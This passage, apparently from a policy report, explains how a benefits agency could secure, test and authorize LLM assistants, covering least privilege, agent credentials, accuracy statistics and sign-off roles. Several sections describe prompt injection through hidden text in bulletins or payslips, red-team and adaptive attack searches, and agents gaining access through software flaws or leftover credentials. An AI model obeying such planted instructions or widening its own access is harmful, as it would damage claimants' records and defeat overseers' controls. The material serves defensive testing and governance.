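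Of these failures, uneven quality across groups fits the security controls least well. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily questions concern disabled claimants, whose rules have more exceptions, and the assistant gets 40 of those wrong and 60 of the other 9,500. Its overall error rate is 1 percent, but its rate for disabled claimants is 8 percent, nearly 13 times the rate for everyone else. An agency with an overall limit of 2 percent would pass the assistant. SA-15(1) lets the agency set a separate limit for each group, but nothing in the control would prompt it to.

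### Whether security controls cover model behavior

NIST makes the best case for using the existing controls and reading them broadly. It describes its Risk Management Framework as technology neutral, so that agencies can apply it to any system "without modification". NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds that SP 800-53 supports managing AI risk "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

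The control catalogue is flexible enough to cover a language model's wrong answers. Under SI-15, the benefits agency could define the expected content as an answer that agrees with the manual, and an assessor could then treat a wrong deadline as a failed control. The agency would record the weakness in the same plan of action and milestones as an unpatched server, without needing a new office, form or profession.

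But assessors don't have to read the controls that way. Under SI-15, one assessor might compare drafts with the manual while another checks only that the output contains no stray computer code, and both could defend their work. A broad reading depends on the assessor already knowing what to look for. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who rely on criteria for traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI, partly because AI often behaves unpredictably.

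Supporters of overlays can reply that NIST would settle these differences by writing one interpretation for everyone and would save agencies from repeating the work, much as FedRAMP does for cloud reviews. The January outline focuses on attacks, but it also covers model behavior. Under CM-4, which covers the impact of changes, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could introduce bias or make output less accurate, and it tells organizations to analyze how changes affect the model's behavior. Under SA-15(1), NIST does not expect organizations to deploy models that miss their own quality metrics.

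These entries would be a real improvement, but they have limits. An agency uses CM-4 when it considers a change, so an assistant that had given wrong answers since its first day might never trigger an analysis. The SA-15(1) entry describes quality metrics as benchmarks for resisting known attacks, not for answering questions correctly. Agencies also don't have to use the overlays. NIST has asked people to suggest controls that are missing from SP 800-53, so a later draft could cover accuracy more directly.

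Others want behavior approved separately from security. The Box Commons, a little-known organization, argues in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that an agent should need a behavioral safety certification before it can act in sensitive settings. SAFE-AI indirectly supports this separation. If MITRE's security specialists consider reliability outside their subject, an agency can hardly use their mapping to show that its assistant is reliable.

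Security controls and accuracy also need different evidence. An assessor can often confirm that a control works by running a few well-chosen trials, such as trying to open a forbidden log, but measuring accuracy takes hundreds of questions and someone who knows the benefit rules.

A behavioral certificate would also create problems. A general certificate would give the benefits agency little more information than a system card does, because it would not cover the agency's manual. There is no agreed error rate for certification, and a second approval could add months.

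Separate evidence is easier to justify than a separate certificate. The benefits agency can use security controls for leaks and injections, test version 1's accuracy on the agency's own questions, and make an acceptable result a condition of using it. Unless version 1 counted as high-impact, the agency would have to impose that condition on itself.

### Limiting what version 3 can do

Version 3 can change case records, but only through the case-management system, and that system can refuse.

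The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. Suppose the agency lets version 3 use only three of the case-management system's 40 operations: reading an assigned case, entering an income figure and adding a note. The agency leaves out closing a case because staff can do that themselves. An assessor can try the other 37 operations from version 3's account and check that the system refuses each one. Repeating some attempts with different cases and caseworkers would make the test more thorough and still keep it manageable.

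Nobody could test the model's language so thoroughly. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones vastly outnumber any set of test questions, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. The permission check avoids this problem because ordinary code in the case-management system compares the requested operation with a list. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to close a case, the system blocks the request, just as it would if the model had made it in error.

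Least privilege limits the damage but doesn't make permitted actions correct. Version 3 could still enter $9,000 for a claimant who earned $900. The case-management system could hold any figure that differs from the old one by more than 25 percent until a person reviews it, though a smaller error, such as $950, might still get through.

The permissions also have to work in practice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents, warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause damage, such as deleting entire datasets. Even an agent with strict limits may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding leftover credentials. The benefits agency would therefore need to remove old accounts and passwords before connecting version 3, because the assessor's 37 tests would not reveal a forgotten administrator password in a shared file.

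### Identities, confirmation and logs

NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. Letting version 3 use each caseworker's login would be the quickest way to connect it, but it would then have all of that caseworker's access, and the records would attribute its changes to the caseworker. If version 3 had its own credentials, the record for a changed income would show that it made the entry while working for a particular caseworker. If the figure were wrong, investigators would know whether to look for a human typing error or a fault in the assistant.

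The credentials should also expire quickly. Software often proves its permission with an access token, a piece of data it presents with each request (unrelated to the tokens an LLM generates). Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. NIST recommends tokens with narrow permissions that work only for a particular service, and notes that developers can also tie them to their rightful holder. Version 3 might receive a token that covers one claimant's case for ten minutes, so a thief who found it in a log the next day couldn't use it.

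Human confirmation can catch some of the errors that an agent's permissions allow, but only if people have time to think. Agents that ask for approval too often can teach people to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this danger to an attack in which someone sends a user so many login requests that the user eventually approves one.

Suppose version 3 proposes 60 changes a day to each caseworker, of which 55 add notes and five enter income figures. Asking for approval of all 60 would make it easy to miss the five that can affect a payment. The agency could let the notes through, log them, and require confirmation only for income. The screen should show the old figure, the new figure and the payslip together, so that the caseworker can check the change without opening other windows. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance.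 These would reduce interruptions, though the person would approve some actions before seeing the details.

An agent's requests for information need limits too. Some systems let an agent ask the user for more input during a task, which is useful when a payslip is illegible but dangerous if the agent asks for a password. The benefits agency should keep passwords out of these exchanges.

Logs let the agency investigate and reverse what the agent did. For each change, the log should record the old and new values, the documents version 3 read, the caseworker it was working for and any confirmation. Neither the model nor the caseworker should be able to edit the log. An assessor can check these requirements by making a test change, finding the matching entry and trying to alter it. If the agency found that version 3 had misread one employer's payslips for a week, it could use the log to find every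 affected claimant and restore the earlier figures.

### NIST's 2026 work on agents

Much of this advice comes from a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that demonstrates security methods with commercial products. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed the project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to connect its actions to a human's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, so it would not cover version 1. Version 3 is close to one of the proposed use cases, agents that help staff with everyday work.

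*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses, but not the practice guide it plans to produce with worked examples from its laboratories.

Other work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents. In November,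 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until December 18. NIST built its predictive AI outline from an earlier edition of that taxonomy, so the new edition could supply the starting list for the overlay on agents.

The government also has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The benefits agency could manage without one while version 3 worked only in the agency's own case-management system. If it later wanted version 3 to check a claimant's earnings with the tax authority, the two agencies would have to agree on how to recognize the agent and what data it could access.

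## Testing the model on the agency's own work

Access limits and output filters can reduce the harm from a wrong answer, but they don't measure how often version 1 gives one. To find out, the benefits agency needs someone to ask the system realistic questions and mark the answers.

### What OMB requires and what it leaves open

Under M-25-21, agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects real-world results. An agency that cannot see inside the model can either query the service or give the vendor test data and get results back. The benefits agency should run its own queries, because a vendor that receives the questions could tune the model to them. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure vendors do not train on test data.

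OMB does not specify how many questions to ask, who should grade the answers or what share may be wrong. No other government-wide rule appears to set a pass mark for an LLM's accuracy. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones. It had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not tell whether the framework contained any thresholds.

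In practice, the agency sets its own pass mark when an official signs the impact assessment and accepts the risk. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this agency-driven approach makes consistent implementation harder. Two agencies could both find that a product is wrong 3 percent of the time, and one could approve it while the other rejected it. That difference might be reasonable if one used the product to find meeting rooms and the other to answer questions about benefits, but less so if one of them had chosen its limit after seeing the score.

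OMB requires the impact assessment to compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, so the benefits agency should also measure how often caseworkers make mistakes when they have only the manual. These duties would apply to version 2, but probably not to version 1.

### NIST's testing guidance

NIST has published several voluntary guides on testing methods. Much of this work comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

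NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on tests in which software sends a model a set of questions and scores the answers. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and reporting the results. NIST says such tests can't meet every objective but may suit organizations short of time or expertise.

An agency that wants to build its own test may get more from NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data on whatever the organization wants to measure. For version 1, one event might be a set of questions about reporting deadlines, and another might be an attempt to plant a false instruction in a policy bulletin.

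| NIST document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, comments closed March 31 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for test results | Published in February |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an organization's own tests | Draft, comments closed October 6 |
| SP 2400-801 | How much AI helps people do a task | Draft, comments open until February 22, 2027 |

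The other main guide is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU. It builds on AI 800-2 and advises outside evaluators on automated tests.

### Defining a failure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends writing down exactly what a test measures before running it. "Accuracy" is too vague for version 1. A better definition would be that the draft agrees with the current manual on every point a claimant might act on. Staff also need to decide how to handle questions the manual doesn't settle, where the correct answer is to say so.

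Errors differ in severity too. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers point out that ordinary accuracy scores treat a badly formatted result and a deleted database as equal failures. When they examined AI agents on a simulated customer service test, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. The benefits agency could set separate limits:

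| Severity | Example in version 1 | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | A wrong deadline that could cost a claimant money | 1 percent |
| Moderate | A draft that reports no rule when the manual has one | 5 percent |
| Minor | The right rule in clumsy wording | None |

A caseworker who gets the moderate error in this table will probably lose a few minutes searching the manual, but one who gets the serious error may not notice it, because it looks like a normal answer.

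### Drawing questions from real work

The best source of test questions is a record of what caseworkers have already asked, such as a year of emails to the agency's policy help desk. Staff would remove claimants' names and pick questions at random. They should not correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing details, because invented questions tend to be tidy and complete.

A random sample will contain few questions on uncommon subjects. If 5 percent of questions concern disabled claimants, a sample of 300 will include about 15 such questions. The assistant could answer all 15 correctly and still have a true error rate as high as 18 percent on that subject. The agency should draw a separate, larger sample of questions about disabled claimants and report those results on their own.

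Asking staff to pick the hard questions is an unreliable way to find the ones the model will get wrong. NIST examined how difficult the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were for 22 models. NIST's *New Report*, which announced AI 800-3, describes only a weak relationship between that difficulty and the difficulty that question writers had assigned. The assistant may therefore fail on a question that an experienced caseworker finds easy.

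The agency will also need two sets of questions, one for adjusting the search software and the model's standing instructions, and another that it keeps hidden until the final test. Otherwise the assistant may do well on 300 familiar questions but poorly on new ones. NIST is applying the same idea on a larger scale in a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

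The final test has to use the exact product that caseworkers will get, including its instructions, because small differences can affect the results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used the developer's recommended prompt for mathematics questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

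### Repeating questions and grading answers

Because an LLM's answers vary, one correct answer doesn't show that the assistant handles a question reliably. Suppose it gets a certain deadline wrong one time in five. Testers who ask about the deadline once have an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, but asking five times gives them a 67 percent chance of seeing it.

Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. They explain that two systems with the same accuracy can need different treatment. If one always fails the same questions, the agency can look for a missing page or a bad search result and fix it. If it fails different questions on each run, there may be nothing specific to repair. Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, the researchers found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. They studied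 agents carrying out tasks, so the result may not fully apply to an assistant that answers questions, but the agency shouldn't assume a newer model will be more consistent.

Experienced caseworkers are the obvious choice to grade the model's answers. Two could mark each answer independently against the manual, with a third settling disagreements. If marking an answer takes four minutes, 300 answers would take each of the first two graders 20 hours. Running every question five times would raise that to 100 hours each, and at that point agencies start to consider using another model to do the grading.

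A model grader receives the question, the assistant's draft, a correct answer written by an expert and a set of marking rules. It passes or fails the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favor what a machine can easily score. For version 1, evaluators might check whether a draft cites the right page but neglect whether it explains the page correctly.

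A grader's agreement with human experts can be misleading. If 30 of 1,500 drafts are wrong, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 98 percent of the time. The agency needs to know how many of the wrong drafts the grader catches.

If the grader catches 24 of the 30 wrong drafts and mistakenly fails 2 percent of the correct ones, or about 29, it fails about 53 drafts in total. That gives an error rate of 3.5 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. Experts could review those 53 drafts in under four hours and clear the correct ones. But six wrong drafts would still be among those that passed, so experts should also grade some of the passed drafts and test the grader on a separate batch of known errors.

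The answer key can also be wrong. The Princeton University researchers found that grading mistakes in their customer service test made agents look overconfident. In a benefits office, a draft may fail because it follows a new rule while the answer key still uses the old one.

### What 300 tests can establish

Suppose version 1 answers 300 independently chosen questions and makes no serious errors. If its true rate of serious failure is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

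*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

A system that fails seriously on more than 1 percent of questions would get through 300 tests without a serious failure less than one time in 20. That limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. After 300 tests with no serious failures, the true rate could well be zero, but it could also be about 1 percent, which would mean about 100 serious failures a day if the system answers 10,000 questions a day.

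| Independent tests | Serious failures | What the result allows, with 95 percent confidence | Failures per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Up to 4.9 percent | Up to about 490 |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1 percent | Up to about 100 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9 to 4.3 percent | About 90 to 430 |
| 2,995 | 0 | Up to 0.1 percent | Up to about 10 |

Six failures in 300 is an observed rate of 2 percent. The range in the table comes from the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion. Because the true rate could be 4 percent, an agency with a 2 percent limit would be safer requiring the top of the range, not just the observed rate, to fall below the limit.

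Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 tests without a single failure. One expert, spending four minutes on each, could grade them in about 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is reasonable for a system used by 2,000 people. But even a very good assistant could fail. If it made a serious error once in 10,000 answers, it would have a 26 percent chance of making at least one in 2,995. The agency could allow for a failure or two by running more tests.

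### Repeats and new kinds of question

All of these calculations assume independent tests, so the agency can't ask 60 questions five times each and count them as 300 tests. If the assistant gave the same answer every time, the repeats would add no information about other questions, and a perfect score would only show a failure rate below 4.9 percent. Real answers vary somewhat, so repeats add some information, but usually less than new questions would. Different questions may not be independent either. If ten of them depend on the same paragraph of the manual, one bad search result could affect all ten.

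In AI 800-3, NIST separates variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. Its researchers tested 22 models on three standard benchmarks. On one benchmark, the models averaged roughly 83 percent on word problems about simple tables and roughly the same on judging logical arguments. They answered each table problem more consistently from run to run than each logical argument, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. An agency could not see these differences from the two averages alone.

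NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The benefits agency cares about the second, since people will ask questions that aren't among the 300 it tested. Estimates of this wider accuracy have larger margins of error because another sample of questions might have been harder. Some pairs of models in NIST's study differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The agency should therefore be careful about choosing between vendors based on a difference as small as 294 correct answers versus 291.

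NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. It can give narrower margins of error but relies on more assumptions. An agency without a statistician could ask each question once and use a simple average, which NIST found gives valid margins for the wider population. For version 1, a sensible compromise would be to ask 300 different questions once to estimate the failure rate, then ask 60 of them four more times to check consistency.

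No formula can predict from these results how the assistant will do on a different kind of question. A test on reporting deadlines is little evidence of how it handles overpayments, and a new law could make last year's sample unrepresentative. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Anyone who had tested only the requests would have badly misjudged how the model would respond to the tasks. The benefits agency could limit version 1 to the subjects it has tested, or have experts check every answer on a new subject until they have seen enough to judge how the assistant performs.

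### Testing staff and model together

Claimants are affected by what caseworkers send, which may be better or worse than the model's draft. The agency can plant errors in drafts, as in the earlier pilot, to see how many mistakes staff catch. To find out whether the assistant helps overall, it also needs to compare their work with that of staff who don't have the assistant.

The agency could randomly assign questions to caseworkers who use only the manual and to caseworkers who use version 1, then grade the final letters from both groups. Suppose caseworkers with only the manual get 3 percent wrong. The model gets 2 percent wrong, and the caseworkers using it catch half of its errors without adding any. The assisted group's error rate is then 1 percent, so the assistant helps even though caseworkers miss half of its errors.

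Using the model can still lead to more errors for some claimants. If it gets 8 percent of answers about disabled claimants wrong and staff again catch half of those errors, 4 percent of the letters to these claimants will contain errors, compared with the 3 percent there might have been if caseworkers had worked alone.

The agency would need roughly 770 letters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3 percent and 1 percent. With 50 caseworkers in each group, that is about 15 letters per person. The agency should plan for somewhat more, because some caseworkers are more careful than others, so letters by the same person are not fully independent. It should also record how long each letter takes, since a slower process with the same error rate would be hard to justify.

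Researchers call this kind of comparison an uplift study. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a draft guide to such studies. The Princeton University researchers say that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. So a good result for version 1 with caseworkers checking its work would be weak evidence for version 3, which can change records itself.

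### Attacking the system deliberately

Ordinary test questions rarely reveal what a determined attacker could do, because attackers look for the unusual input that works. Red teaming tests a system by having people or software act as attackers. M-25-21's testing practice does not specifically mention red teaming, but an agency that tested only ordinary questions would have a weak basis for accepting the risk of prompt injection.

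A red team for version 1 might hide an instruction in a bulletin, try to extract another caseworker's questions, or ask for a letter that misstates someone's rights. For version 3, it would hide text in a payslip and see whether the assistant tried to close a case. Each attack needs a clear goal so graders can tell whether it worked. The agency should test with invented claimants in a separate copy of the case-management system.

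CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why a list of known attacks is not enough. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. Evaluators hid instructions in these to try to make the model perform one of four malicious tasks. They tested 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then used the most effective one on another set. According to CAISI, none of the public attacks succeeded.

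CAISI then used software that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models in the comparison. A benefits agency that had tried only the public attacks would have seen a perfect score and could easily have stopped testing.

A red team's results don't show how often the system will fail in daily use, because the team chooses attacks that might succeed. If three of 40 attacks work, that doesn't mean 7.5 percent of caseworkers' questions will cause trouble. Each successful attack shows a weakness that the agency must fix or knowingly accept. After a fix, the team should try variations of the attack, because a filter that blocks the original wording may miss a paraphrase.

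### What CAISI's evaluations offer an agency

CAISI mainly tests general abilities and risks to national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the abilities of foreign systems among its priorities. CAISI's results don't show how well a model reads an agency's benefits manual, but they are an independent check on developers' scores.

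CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop ones that gave inconvenient results. To check its setup, it also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Four of the benchmarks give a good idea of the pattern:

| Benchmark | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
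|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | Restricted | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public science questions, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with restricted questions.

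This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. The restricted tests measure different skills, and scores near 90 percent leave little room for models to differ. But it is a good reason for the benefits agency to write its own test and keep it private. The agency could also reproduce a vendor's published score, as CAISI does, to help tell a poor model from a badly configured one.

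It is unclear how much of this work agencies will be able to see in future. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But the center released the draft on uplift studies 16 days later, so it is still issuing guidance on methods.

### Comparing models on USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a shared platform where agencies can try models from different vendors. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) explains that agencies can compare tools side by side at no up-front cost and track performance on dashboards. The benefits agency could send the same 100 questions to several models, with the relevant manual passages attached, and have caseworkers grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would eliminate weak candidates at low cost. The agency would still need to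 test version 1, because its search software and standing instructions also affect the answers.

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA improve testing on its USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterward. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. GSA's and NIST's announcements describe these plans but give no scores from model comparisons on the platform.

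### The shortage of published agency results

Federal agencies have published very little about how well their own LLM tools perform. Few, if any, seem to have released a useful report, which would describe the test questions, the graders, the number of runs and the failures. GSA said in late 2025 that it was testing chatbots that answer common questions about federal programs, which is close to what version 1 does, but it gave no error rate.

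This is partly because OMB's rules require agencies to publish summaries of their high-impact determinations and waivers, but not their test results. An agency can therefore report that it completed testing without revealing whether the tool got one answer in 200 wrong or one in ten.

The benefits agency has good reasons to withhold some details. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and a full red team report would help attackers. But the agency could publish its method, the number of tests, the failures at each level of severity and a few retired questions without much risk. Other agencies could then learn from its mistakes, and claimants' advocates could check whether the limits were reasonable.

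### Testing or a staged release

Some managers would rather start with a small, closely watched release than spend months on tests. This approach has advantages, because real caseworkers ask things that nobody thought to put in a test. A release to 50 caseworkers would also produce 250 questions a day, giving the agency about 3,000 real drafts in 12 working days. If experts graded all of them and found no serious errors, the agency could support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

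A small release also limits the damage from errors. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong and the agency takes ten working days to notice, 50 caseworkers will have received about 25 wrong drafts, compared with about 1,000 if the system had been released to all 2,000 caseworkers.

A staged release finds errors by exposing real claimants to them, and it works only if someone is checking for them. A claimant who gets a wrong deadline may never learn that it was wrong, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are correct.

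A combination of methods would suit Version 1. The agency could begin with the 300-question test and a red team exercise, then run the assistant for two weeks on questions sent to the policy help desk without showing anyone the drafts. Next, it could release the assistant to 50 caseworkers and have experts grade 300 randomly chosen drafts before expanding to 500 caseworkers.

The agency should decide beforehand what results would make it stop. A rule to halt at seven or more serious failures in those 300 drafts would stop a system with a true failure rate of 4 percent about 95 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 percent only about 3 percent of the time. For version 3, whose mistakes can stop a payment, the agency should do much more of its testing on invented cases before the assistant handles real records.

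## Who signs for the remaining risk

After testing, the benefits agency knows roughly how often version 1 is wrong and which security weaknesses remain. Someone has to decide whether to run it anyway. Many people take part in that decision, but few can stop a launch. The official with the most power may never see the accuracy results.

### Who can stop a launch

A good documented case is GSA's *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), the latest version of the procedure that GSA uses for its own systems. This table combines GSA's roles with the powers of Chief AI Officers in AGORA's copy of M-25-21:

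| Official or office | Part in the decision | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Accepts the remaining risk | Can refuse the ATO |
| Chief information security officer | Reviews the evidence and signs the ATO letter first | Can hold up the letter by directing changes |
| Senior privacy official | Does the same for systems that need a privacy impact assessment | Can hold up the letter by directing changes |
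| Chief AI Officer | Certifies pilots, grants waivers, and can reclassify a use as high-impact | Can refuse a pilot or waiver, but has no general veto |
| Contracting officer | Makes sure the contract has the right security and privacy terms | Can hold up the purchase, but not the ATO |
| System owner | Runs the system and fixes its weaknesses | Can withdraw the system, but not approve it |
| System security officer | Assembles the evidence | Advises |
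| Independent assessor | Tests the controls and reports what failed | Advises, though some failures rule out a full ATO |
| FedRAMP | Certifies the vendor's cloud service | None over the agency's decision |

The advisers have more influence than the table suggests. According to *An introduction to ATOs*, the authorizing official usually relies on the system security officer's opinion about which risks are acceptable. The assessor's findings can also prevent a full ATO. At GSA, a system still can't get one if it fails any of the critical controls, which the agency called "showstoppers" until June.

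Agencies differ on who the authorizing official is. Digital.gov's guide names the chief information officer or their designee. At GSA, it is the head of the service or office responsible for the system, who can delegate the role in writing. The difference matters for an LLM because the head of the benefits program would understand how a missed deadline affects a claimant, while a chief information officer would probably be better at judging the risk of an unpatched server.

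FedRAMP describes itself as neither an oversight nor an enforcement body. An agency that uses a cloud provider "can never outsource its responsibility for governance", according to *Office of Inspector General Best Practices for Cloud Computing* (2026), a white paper for auditors from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which brings together agencies' internal watchdogs.

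### What the authorizing official reads

GSA's standard package has five documents:

- **System security plan:** what the system consists of and how it meets each control.
- **Security assessment report:** what the assessor found, how serious each problem is and what to do about it.
- **Plan of action and milestones:** the open weaknesses, with dates for fixing them.
- **Certification letter:** prepared by security staff after they have checked the package.
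- **ATO letter:** the decision itself, ready for signature.

For version 1, the security plan would describe the search software, the logs and the connection to the vendor. If the assessment report showed that one caseworker could read another's questions, the plan of action would give a date for fixing that. GSA requires a separate entry for every open finding, however minor, so the official can see what is still wrong with the system's security.

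An independent assessor must examine every system rated moderate or high. Assessors count as independent if they have no conflict of interest over the system, even if they come from GSA's own pool. For each weakness, the assessor estimates how likely a threat is to exploit it and how much harm would follow. GSA's list of threats includes attackers, users' accidents and "structural" threats to a system's components. An assessor could perhaps stretch the structural category to cover a model that misreads the manual, but few would think to.

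The privacy official, where needed, and the chief information security officer sign the letter before the authorizing official gets a briefing and chooses one of three outcomes:

1. **Approve.** The system can run without restrictions, for up to three years under the standard process.
2. **Approve with conditions.** The system can run with limits. The plan of action must explain in detail how staff will correct the problems behind those limits, and they submit an updated package when they have finished.
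3. **Deny.** The system cannot run.

With the second option, the official could limit version 1 to 500 caseworkers or to certain subjects, but GSA designed it for problems that somebody can fix by a certain date. The agency can lower an LLM's error rate with better search software or clearer instructions, but it may never get the rate to zero, so listing "sometimes gives wrong answers" in the plan of action with a completion date of June 30 would be dishonest.

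### When nobody signs for wrong answers

For a high-impact use, the person who accepts the risk signs the impact assessment. If version 2 of the system recommends rejecting eligible claimants, the agency can look up who accepted that risk.

Version 1 may have no one who signs for its remaining risk if the agency decides that it is not high-impact. OMB tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk for AI uses in general, but it requires a signature only when the use is high-impact.

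By signing an authorization to operate (ATO), the authorizing official arguably already accepts the risk of wrong answers, since an ATO accepts risk to individuals. But nobody can seriously weigh an error rate that is missing from the authorization package. After a series of incorrect letters, the security official could fairly say that the program was responsible for policy advice, while the program head could just as fairly point to the ATO.

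Some AI features may not reach an authorizing official. GSA has a lighter process, called an approval to use, for features and services added to systems that already have an ATO. For instance, security staff and other stakeholders review marketplace add-ons and put them on an approved or rejected list. If the benefits agency had the same process and bought version 1 as an add-on to its office software, it could start using the assistant without a new ATO decision.

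GSA has a second set of checks that could catch this. In March, GSA (2026) updated its directive on the responsible use of AI, which also requires staff to follow existing security and privacy rules. GSA's *SI governance*, which uses the administration's new name for AI, describes an oversight committee that takes in proposed uses and develops a method for rating their risk, and a governance board above it that makes decisions. Somebody at GSA should therefore at least look at a tool like version 1, although the page does not specify who accepts the risk of the tool's errors.

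### A risk acceptance for version 1

The benefits agency could fill the gap with a short document modeled on GSA's acceptance-of-risk letters. GSA intends these letters for weaknesses the system owner has little or no power to fix, such as a flaw in a commercial product that only its maker can update. In the letter, staff must explain why the agency cannot fix the problem and what it has done to reduce the risk. The letter lasts a year at most, or 60 days for the most urgent flaws, including those attackers are known to be exploiting. If the problem outlasts the letter, staff must write a new one with current reasons.

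GSA uses these letters for security weaknesses, but an LLM's errors raise much the same difficulty, because the agency cannot repair the vendor's model. Suppose version 1 made no serious errors in the 300-question test, and caseworkers caught 180 of 200 planted errors. The core of the acceptance could read:

> Version 1 made no serious errors on 300 test questions, so its true rate of serious error could be as high as 1 percent. Caseworkers caught 90 percent of the errors we planted in its drafts.
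>
> At 10,000 questions a day, as many as 10 serious errors a day could reach claimants. A claimant who relies on one could report a new job late and lose money.
>
> Caseworkers may use version 1 only to draft answers on subjects we have tested, and must check each draft against the manual. They may not use it to translate claimants' documents or to recommend decisions.
>
> This acceptance expires in 12 months. We will withdraw version 1 sooner if experts find seven or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 300 drafts, if caseworkers catch fewer than 80 percent of planted errors, or if the vendor replaces the model before we have tested the new one.
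>
> *Signed by the head of the benefits program*

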